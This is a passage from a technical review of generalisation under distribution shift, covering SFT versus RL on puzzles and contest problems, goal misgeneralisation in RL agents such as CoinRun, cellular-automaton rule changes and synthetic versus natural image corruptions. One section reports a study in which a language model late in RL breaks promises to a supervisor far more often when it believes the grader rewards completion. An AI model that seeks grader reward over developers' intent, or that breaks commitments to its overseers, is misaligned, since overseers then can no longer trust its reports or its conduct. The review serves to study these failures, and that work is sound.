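In the first three rows, the models scored almost as well with the new prompt and old scoring as on the original task. They can't have done this by luck, because a Sokoban puzzle takes a whole series of correct moves. They must have read the position of the boxes, worked out a solution and written it in words that the prompt had just replaced. The skill was therefore intact, and the models had ignored the instruction. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction was identical in every training example, so the models learned to treat it as irrelevant. (The same two explanations, a lost skill and a skill used under the wrong rule, compete when the rules change for agents trained from scratch.)

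Qwen in the card game is an exception. It scored 1% under the old rules and about 24% under the new ones, so it mostly wasn't still using the old values. Its fall from 61% must have another cause, which the control doesn't identify.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If unchanging prompts caused the failure, varied prompts should prevent it. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues gave the four moves new random names in every training example and stated the names in the prompt. For the card game, they trained on several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9. In separate runs, they replaced the bare answers with chain-of-thought examples. They also combined the two changes.

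These are the results for Qwen on Sokoban. The column for renamed moves is an average over three sets of names.

| Training | Original | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
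| RL | 90% | 67% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

In the card game, Qwen scored:

| Training | Original | Face cards all 7 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 61% | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78% | 70% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 29% |
| RL | 93% | 87% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

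Training on varied prompts alone nearly solved the problem of renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Training on reasoning examples helped with puzzles that had two boxes or five cards, but not with the larger Sokoban grid, where Qwen did worse than when it was trained on answers alone. Llama showed the same pattern on altered instructions, except that reasoning examples alone helped it less with renamed moves.

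The card results also separate two shifts that Chu and colleagues had combined. Face cards worth 7 change the rule but involve only familiar numbers, while cards from 14 to 19 introduce unfamiliar ones. Varied prompts helped a great deal with the changed rule but hardly at all with the unfamiliar numbers. With Chu and colleagues' values of 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. Reasoning examples raised both to 86%. The unchanging prompt therefore only partly explains why SFT failed the original card test. Training on bare answers also doesn't seem to teach arithmetic that extends to larger numbers.

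Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with suitable data can match or surpass RL. Their comparison has several weaknesses:

- The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT models were copying a product of RL.
- They describe varied prompts only for SFT. If RL had unchanging prompts, the fairer comparison is with SFT on reasoning alone, which did worse than RL on renamed moves (58% against 67%) and slightly better with face cards worth 7.
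- RL never learned Sokoban properly with Llama. It reached only 43% on the original puzzles, so its low scores on altered ones reveal little about generalisation.
- For every method, they report the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including the shifted ones. Somebody who doesn't know the shift in advance couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a similar confound between training method and written reasoning. Models had to calculate probabilities from a description of causes and effects. The RL models reasoned before answering, while the main SFT models answered directly. When training and test questions were of the same kind, RL did better than SFT on two of three kinds of question for models with at least 7 billion parameters, but worse on all three for a 3-billion-parameter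 model. A 32-billion-parameter model prompted to reason, without fine-tuning, also beat one of the same size fine-tuned to answer directly. Some of RL's apparent advantage on these questions may therefore come from writing out the calculation.

### Five distances from the same problem

The card game and Sokoban each test a few separate shifts. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far learning from one problem extends to less similar ones. It pairs each of 64 programming-contest problems, called seeds, with test problems that share less and less with it.

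| Level | Test problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The seed itself, solved in Python as in training | Can a girl cross a two-row maze whose cells turn to lava and back? |
| D1 | The same problem, solved in C++ | The same maze |
| D2 | The same task and test cases with a new story | Can a trolley cross two railway lines whose segments close and reopen? |
| D3 | A different problem from the same family of algorithms | What is the smallest number of buses between two cities? |
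| D4 | A recent contest problem with no intended link to the seed | Does a path of exactly *k* steps exist after adding an edge to a tree? |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories for D2. As a check, Google's Gemini-3-Pro solved each rewritten problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original test cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the 64 seeds. In SFT, the model learned to reproduce reference solutions and their reasoning. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several solutions to each problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. They rewarded a solution only if it passed every test case. For in-context learning (ICL), they put one solved seed in the prompt.

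They saved checkpoints throughout training and compared SFT with RL at points where both solved about the same share of the seeds. The table gives pass rates, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

| Method | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| SFT, recall near 0.7 | 69% | 44% | 29% | 18% | 20% |
| RL, recall near 0.7 | 71% | 63% | 43% | 32% | 34% |
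| SFT, recall near 0.4 | 42% | 41% | 29% | 19% | 19% |
| RL, recall near 0.4 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 24% | 29% |
| ICL with the matching seed | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |

With recall near 0.7, RL leads by 19 points at D1 and by 14 at each of the other levels. The SFT model learned to solve most of the seeds, but it did no better than the untrained model when the same tasks had a new story.

At a recall near 0.4, SFT's pass rate at D1 was seven points higher than RL's. SFT made nearly all of its gains at D1 in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 1,800, its recall of the seeds rose by 27 points, but its pass rate at D1 rose by only three. RL's pass rate at D1 kept rising along with its recall. SFT's early lead is uncertain, because with 64 problems the standard error of a single pass rate can reach six points.

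An analysis of failed attempts, which GPT-5.2 labelled by cause, suggests why SFT gained nothing at D2. On the original seeds, the untrained model chose an unsuitable algorithm 116 times, the SFT model 62 times and the RL model 44 times. With new stories, the counts were 177, 172 and 125. The SFT model had apparently learned to choose the right algorithm when it recognised the wording of a seed, while the RL model kept some of its improvement when the wording changed.

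At D0, the ICL prompt contains a solution to the same problem the model has to solve, so the 65% measures use of the prompt and not memory. ICL also did well with a different programming language and did better than RL with a new story. It scored below the untrained model at D3 and D4, where the example no longer solved the same task. Zhang and colleagues had supplied the matching seed themselves, but when a language model chose from all 64 seeds instead, it found the right one every time at D0 to D2, and the pass rates hardly changed. The best possible score can be calculated for in-context regression but not for these problems, so nobody knows how much an ideal learner could have gained from the examples at D3 and D4.

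### What to hold equal

Longer training tends to improve both recall of the seeds and success on close variants, so a method can seem to generalise better just because it has learned the seeds more thoroughly. For example, SFT at 69% recall beats RL at 41% recall on D1, by 44% to 34%. When both have recall near 70%, RL leads by 63% to 44%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this confound by comparing checkpoints with matched recall.

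Models matched on recall still differ in other ways. SFT needed 1,900 training steps to reach 0.7 and RL needed 220, although each RL step also involves generating and checking new solutions. The pass rate on the seeds also reflects more than memorisation, because a model may solve a seed either by remembering the solution or by having become better at programming, which would also help at D4. RL raised the pass rate on unrelated problems by 12 points and SFT lowered it by two, so general skill probably accounts for more of RL's "recall" than of SFT's, and the two models may have memorised different amounts even though they solve the same number of seeds.

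The source of the example solutions also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on correct solutions that the model had generated before training. With recall near 0.7, the resulting model scored 40% at D1, 31% at D2, 31% at D3 and 33% at D4. It nearly matched RL at D3 and D4, so the SFT objective alone can't explain why SFT on reference solutions fell below the untrained model at those levels. RL still led by a wide margin at D1 and a smaller one at D2.

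Compilation failures can't account for most of RL's lead over SFT at D1. SFT on reference solutions produced C++ code that didn't compile in 17.6% of attempts, compared with 5.5% for RL. But SFT on the model's own solutions did so in only 6.8% of attempts and still scored far below RL.

Matching the methods on a different quantity, the number of training solutions, can remove RL's advantage. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, which had generated eight solutions per problem. When SFT used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, it almost matched RL. With about 98,000 incorrect solutions added to match RL's total, SFT did as well as RL, and with a mixture of solutions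 from two models it did better.

These benchmarks don't apply a controlled shift, and some of the differences in scores may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, one of the SFT models scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score around 10%, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form. As with renamed moves in Sokoban, a model can score very low on a test and still have the skill being tested.

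The length of training can also reverse the conclusion. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, its scores on several other kinds of task had barely improved or had fallen. After eight passes, it scored 63% on difficult science questions, up from 44% before fine-tuning, and 55% on programming, up from 38%. A comparison with RL after one pass would have missed most of this improvement. Longer training doesn't always help, since SFT on the 64 contest seeds stayed below the untrained model at D3 from step 100 to step 1,900. The set of 20,480 problems is much larger and more varied, which may explain the difference.

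### Difficulty, model size and the number of seeds

Matching on recall doesn't make the problems at the five levels equally hard. Their average difficulty rating, on the scale of the contest site Codeforces, rises from 1706 at D0 and D1 to 1736 at D2, 1905 at D3 and 2076 at D4. A decline from D0 to D4 could therefore partly reflect harder problems. Zhang and colleagues limited this effect by selecting problems that the untrained model solved only some of the time, and its pass rate stays between 22% and 29% at every level. The change from this baseline is more informative than the pass rate alone, but some problems may still be harder to improve on than others. Training a model on other problems like those at D3 and D4 would show how much improvement was possible, much as TT does in Calderon and colleagues' target drop.

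SFT and RL are tested on the same problems at each level, so difficulty affects the comparison between them less than it affects the shape of each method's profile. However, the order of the levels furthest from the seeds is uncertain. With recall near 0.7, RL gained 8 points at D3 and 12 at D4, although D4 is supposed to be further from the seeds.

The main results also come from one 4-billion-parameter model and 64 seeds. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With recall near 0.5, RL led SFT by 13% to 6% at D1, 25% to 20% at D2, 18% to 11% at D3 and 9% to 7% at D4, though Zhang and colleagues describe the far levels as converging. In another repeat with 256 seeds, RL again led at D1 and by less at D2, but the methods had similar pass rates at D3 and D4. RL's lead on close variants is therefore better supported than its lead on distant problems,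 which may depend on the small number of seeds.

### What the three studies jointly support

Chu et al. and Lin et al. found, with different models, that SFT on bare answers with an unchanging prompt can severely reduce performance when the rules change, although the control with old scoring shows that the underlying skill survived in several cases. The failure isn't inherent in SFT, because Lin et al. prevented most of it by changing the examples, and Zhang et al. got better results on distant problems by using the model's own solutions. RL still generalised better than SFT on standard examples in most of these comparisons, and it stayed ahead on close variants of the contest problems even when SFT used better examples. The three studies therefore don't support a general rule that SFT memorises and RL generalises, because their results depend on the training data as well as the method.

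RL can fail in a similar way when its training tasks are too narrow. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, along with an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce it. After RL, the model scored about 90% on functions it hadn't seen in training. Its score stayed above 80% when the task required more solutions, but fell to 6% on functions that changed the length of the string. On the original task, the model worked backwards from the output in 85% of its responses. On the three hardest shifts, it did so in fewer than half, and otherwise guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space.

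Pang and Wang improved the results by adding training functions for which each output has exactly one possible input. These tasks were less like the test, which always asked for several solutions, but training on them rewarded working backwards. Under the harder shifts, the model trained on the mixture worked backwards almost twice as often and was much more accurate. Its accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

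## Telling lost skill from a wrongly learned goal

Some fine-tuned language models that scored zero after a rule change could still solve the puzzle, but answered under the old rule. Agents that act in an environment can fail in a similar way. A delivery robot might find its way around an unfamiliar building and still take the parcel to the wrong room. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills outside its training distribution but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent causes accidents while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

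To test for goal misgeneralisation, an experimenter trains an agent in an environment where two goals always lead to the same behaviour, then makes one change so that they lead to different behaviour. The design resembles a test for spurious correlations in images, except that the shortcut is a goal instead of a feature such as colour.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a route doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by RL on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and left the rest of the game unchanged.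 The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers counted two outcomes to measure competence and goal separately. A capability failure is a run in which the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation is a run in which the agent misses the coin but reaches the end. They counted capability failures only on the training distribution, but a run with goal misgeneralisation is evidence of skill on the test levels, because the agent has to get past the obstacles to reach the end.

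Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. Small movements of the coin can also be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by treating the coin as invisible. Even agents trained without any moved coins missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

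The agents could also have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 runs in which it got that far. However, the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. This part had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

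### Why reward alone isn't enough

An agent that falls into lava and an agent that runs past the coin both get no reward, so a drop in average reward looks the same whether the agent has lost its skill or learned the wrong goal.

An agent can also get a fairly high reward without pursuing the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a crude policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's better avoidance of enemies and obstacles could easily explain the difference, so its score doesn't show that it usually looked for the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

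### When only a few levels separate the goals

The 2% result could give the impression that a few varied levels are always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why they may not be. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separate the two goals, and that the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each level that separates them. Its average shortfall from the best possible agent is therefore

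$$V_{best} - V_{wrong} \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha$$

Training never finds an exactly optimal agent. If it stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. The argument shows only that this can happen, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how often the separating levels had to occur in practice to prevent it.

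Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three maze tasks and varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Ordinary RL needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. With smaller shares, agents got little reward on the separating levels but scored highly there when scored on the wrong goal instead, so they had kept their skill.

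Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so these methods tend to show it more levels with the cheese elsewhere. In the corner task, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels had it outside the corner. When none of the original levels did, the methods had no such levels to select, but one still succeeded when it could edit levels to create some.

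### A language model's grader and its developers

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, is the strongest recent extension to language models. A model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers intend, as long as the grader (the program that scores answers in RL) rewards what the developers want.

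To separate the two goals, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the preferences of the grader and OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both sets describe what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so that the model can't just imitate behaviour it has read about.

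Using two parties with opposite preferences matters because, in earlier trials with documents about only one party, models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing. A model told only that the grader likes a certain style might then adopt that style to please the user.

In the main test of honesty, the model has to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 runs per condition.

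| Version of the model | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later in training, the model's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Both versions come from a capabilities-focused OpenAI o3 training run with no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released product. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

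Højmark and colleagues also used coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They excluded runs without a valid solution, so a failure to write working code couldn't count as a preference. The shift towards the grader's preference, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during RL, while the results for conflicts between other parties changed much less.

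To check the method, they trained three models, each to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. An unnoticed difference between the documents could still bias the results towards one party, but this wouldn't easily explain why the same kind of documents had a larger effect later in RL.

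### Whether the training data specified the goal

The CoinRun agent arguably made no mistake. When every coin is at the right-hand end, the training data fit "go right" as well as "get the coin", and only the experimenter's intention makes one of them correct. DataAlchemy's withheld operations raised the same problem for language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution, and proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective on other distributions. Langosco and colleagues accept that their training left the goal underspecified, and say that misgeneralisation is then unavoidable unless the learning method happens to favour the intended behaviour.

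The experiment measures how an agent resolves this ambiguity. If the data leave two goals open, something else determines which one the agent learns, and developers need to know what it is. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B. They fine-tuned both on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both copies saw the same cheese data, so those data can't explain the difference.

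*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) avoids the objection by not designating a correct goal at test. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach another object. They then showed each agent 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. They used some of these choices to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even though they had never had to choose between those objects in training. Goals from the first stage of training also continued to influence agents after the second.

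Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two results suggest that an agent's preference for shape or colour depends on the particular objects and training, so it may not carry over to another environment.

The objection holds for agents that never saw a moved coin in training, but not for the experiments in which a few training levels distinguished the goals. When 1% of the training levels had cheese away from the corner, an agent could earn the maximum reward only by going for the cheese, yet ordinary RL still produced agents that went to the corner.

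Adding such cases is harder when the unintended goal is reward itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on any new training example, so the example can't penalise the model's reason for its answer. Moving the coin works because the reward moves with the coin instead of staying at the end of the level.

### Changing the rules of a cellular automaton

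A controlled shift can also keep the goal fixed and change how the environment responds to actions. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) does this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly updates by a rule. The row has 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and the agent's goal is to make them all 0 within 32 steps. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then every cell takes a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new cell value to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The agent sees the cells and the time but not the rule, which stays the same throughout an episode.

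The test rules never occur in training. To get a varied selection, Pan measured how each rule behaves in short simulations and chose rules that were far apart on these measures. The main test set has 30 rules. Pan also tested agents with 64 steps instead of 32 and repeated the comparison on five different splits.

| Method | How it works | Success on training rules | Success on test rules |
|---|---|---|---|
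| DQN | Learns the value of each action | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| DQN + CURL | Also learns features that survive small changes to the tape | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| DQN + RAD | Also trains on tapes with flipped or shifted cells | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| PEARL-DQN | Infers a summary of the current rule from recent steps | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| PPO | Adjusts the probability of each action | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| PPO + DR | Adds domain randomisation | 6.9% | 4.0% |
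| DreamerV3-style | Learns a model of the environment and practises in it | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Every method lost between 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points, or roughly a third of its successes. Pan attributes this mainly to the change of rule, but the test rules may also be harder. Twenty-two of the 30 test rules are chaotic, meaning the cells change irregularly. In a small check with one episode per rule, a planner that knew the true rule solved none of the chaotic cases and two of the other eight. Comparing this planner's success on the training and test rules would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

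The agents also had little skill to lose. Under rule 204, a cell changes only when the agent flips it, so flipping each 1 in turn always solves the task in time. Yet DQN with CURL or RAD had a success rate of zero even when Pan trained it on that rule alone.

A method that tracks the probability of each candidate rule did much better, with 27.3% success on training rules and 20.2% on test rules. It also beat the planner's 18.7% in the main evaluation, because the planner looked only eight steps ahead and tried a limited number of random action sequences. Working out the current rule seems to help a lot, though only this method starts with the list of possible rules. As with the fine-tuned language models, an agent might also act well for a rule that no longer applies. An experimenter can't detect this from success rates, but could check whether the agent's actions would have brought the tape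 closer to zero under a training rule.

Pan's advice on statistics is useful beyond Tape. Pan recommends training each method from many random starting points, called seeds, because a few runs can give an unstable ranking. Pan used 20 seeds and resampled their results 2,000 times to get 95% confidence intervals. To measure the drop from training to test, Pan subtracted each seed's test score from its own training score before resampling, which kept the two scores paired. PPO's drop was 2.8 points (interval 2.6 to 3.0). Pan puts more weight on effect sizes and intervals than on significance tests.

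Pan also advises reporting how close agents came to the goal when complete success is rare. This is sensible, but Tape's figures on closeness contradict each other. DQN's average final distance on training rules is 0.927 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 13.2% of its episodes ended within 0.1 of the goal. Even if all the remaining episodes had ended at the maximum distance, the average would be at most about 0.88.

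The narrow confidence intervals also reflect only the randomness of training. Every seed used the same 30 test rules, and a different selection could move the drop outside the intervals. Resampling the rules as well as the seeds would account for that uncertainty.

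## Whether findings from controlled shifts hold for natural ones

The main objection to controlled shifts is that experimenters gain control by making their data artificial. Classifying coloured hearts has no practical use, and two real hospitals never differ in just one attribute. How much this matters depends on what a finding is supposed to predict. A finding about why models fail holds for a natural shift if they fail there for the same reason, such as relying on small local details. A ranking of methods holds if the same method does best under both shifts, and an effect size holds if a method gains about as many points under both. A finding can hold in one of these ways and not in the others, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from treating them as a single question.

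### Altered photographs and real ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, for instance by adding noise, simulated fog or adversarial changes (tiny changes chosen to fool a network). A shift is natural if the images are unaltered. Their natural shifts include ImageNet-v2 (a replication of ImageNet) and neighbouring video frames.

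"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluates models by effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts. Among models with special training or extra data, robustness on ImageNet-v2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Most methods designed to improve robustness had little or no effect on the natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but in the best case it only reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

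ImageNet-v2 isn't an ideal test, because most of the fall in accuracy came from the way Recht and colleagues selected the images. The accurate models that stood out were also only one or two points above their predicted accuracy, which leaves little variation for any synthetic test to predict. These problems can't be the whole explanation, because Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts.

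Their correlations are also based on averages over many kinds of corruption. No single synthetic test predicted every natural shift, but some were more informative than others. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes were unusually consistent between neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their resistance to tiny changes therefore carried over to real video, but they were still less accurate on the shifted frames than comparable networks with ordinary training.

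Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed the general conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Training it with two synthetic augmentations, AugMix and DeepAugment, cut the error to 53.2%. AugMix combines simple image operations at random, and DeepAugment distorts images by disturbing the inside of a network that processes them. Error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% before and 8.0% after), so the gain didn't come from better recognition in general. Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain in a later version of their paper, where the combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

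Augmentation was much less useful on photographs of shopfronts from Google StreetView. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them on pictures that differed only in year, camera or country. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on the original distribution, 28.6% with the older camera and 56.7% in France. AugMix, the best of the augmentations, reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%. French shopfronts may also be harder to classify, but no network trained in France was available to check this.

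The shopfront test creates a controlled shift using only real photographs, so controlled shifts don't always require artificial data. But researchers need records of the photographs' attributes, and "country" still combines architecture, signs and many other differences, just as "hospital" combines many differences in Camelyon17.

The two papers differ mainly in how they summarise the data. Synthetic augmentation helped with natural shifts that mainly changed texture and fine detail, but did little when buildings looked different or when the position and visibility of clothes changed. This is consistent with the idea that augmentation makes a network rely less on texture. It doesn't justify Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that the results are a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, because the same methods failed on two of their four datasets.

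### Similar rankings, smaller gains

Blur provides the clearest comparison of ranking with effect size. Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten networks on photographs blurred by software and on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. The table shows six of the networks, with gains given as reductions in error compared with the plain ResNet-50.

| Network | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur | Gain, synthetic | Gain, real |
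|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| With more pretraining data | 59% | 54.8% | 6 | 3.9 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 58% | 54.3% | 7 | 4.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 | 4.5 |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 | 4.3 |
| With both augmentations | 45% | 51.7% | 20 | 7.0 |

Across all ten networks, errors on the synthetic and natural tests have a rank correlation of about 0.94, and the same network is best on both. However, its gain is only seven points on the natural test, compared with 20 on the synthetic one.

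The gains also shrank unevenly. More pretraining data and a larger network kept nearly two thirds of their gains on real blur, while the augmentations kept between 35% and 45%. AugMix beat the larger network by four points on synthetic blur but matched it on real blur. Distortions made by software may resemble each other more than they resemble blur from a badly focused camera, even when they differ, as those in the augmentations and the test did. With 1,000 photographs, each score on real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the middle four is uncertain.

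In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, pretraining also helped more on controlled shifts than on natural ones. It raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 22.5 points on their controlled datasets and by 15.2 on the three natural ones. For the smaller ResNet-18, the gains were 19.1 and 7.7 points. The natural datasets involve different tasks, so the smaller gains may have causes besides the kind of shift.

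Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained networks on clear images, then compared the networks' scores on images corrupted by software with their scores on real driving images.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
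|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph shifted conditions. The first two correlations support using synthetic tests to rank networks, but the last two don't. Scores in real fog correlated more closely with scores under synthetic frost, made by laying a picture of frost over the image, than with scores under synthetic fog. A corruption's name is therefore a poor guide to which real condition it represents.

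The average of 0.759 doesn't contradict the 0.24 found by Taori and colleagues, because Agnihotri and colleagues didn't subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy. A network that is better at segmentation in general will tend to score higher on both tests. The 0.759 shows how well the synthetic test predicts which network will do best in bad weather, while Taori and colleagues measured whether the synthetic test adds anything to an ordinary one.

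Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, addressed both questions at a much larger scale. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers and used 172 dataset pairs in which the second dataset had a natural shift from the first. They also corrupted test images from the training distribution in 17 ways at five severities. Accuracy on the corrupted images was strongly correlated with accuracy under the natural shift. But after they adjusted for ordinary accuracy, much as effective robustness does, accuracy on the corrupted images added little information.

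Accuracy on other real datasets with a shift was the most useful predictor, even after the same adjustment, so a practitioner who has such data should use it to choose a model. This advantage probably depends on how similar those datasets are to the one that matters.

Wenzel and colleagues also found that the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy varied across dataset pairs. On some pairs, the two rose together along a line. On others, models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy differed widely after the shift, all models did badly after it, or there was no clear pattern. They found no pair in which better ordinary accuracy systematically went with worse shifted accuracy. Effective robustness relies on the linear relation, so it isn't a meaningful correction on every dataset.

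Even a realistic synthetic shift may not predict the size of a natural shift's effect. A classifier scored much lower on the real weather images in OOD-CV than on the generated ones in CNS-Bench. For images, then, the evidence that findings transfer is best for mechanisms that involve texture and fine detail, mixed for rankings and weak for effect sizes.

### A forecasting rule that failed on real data

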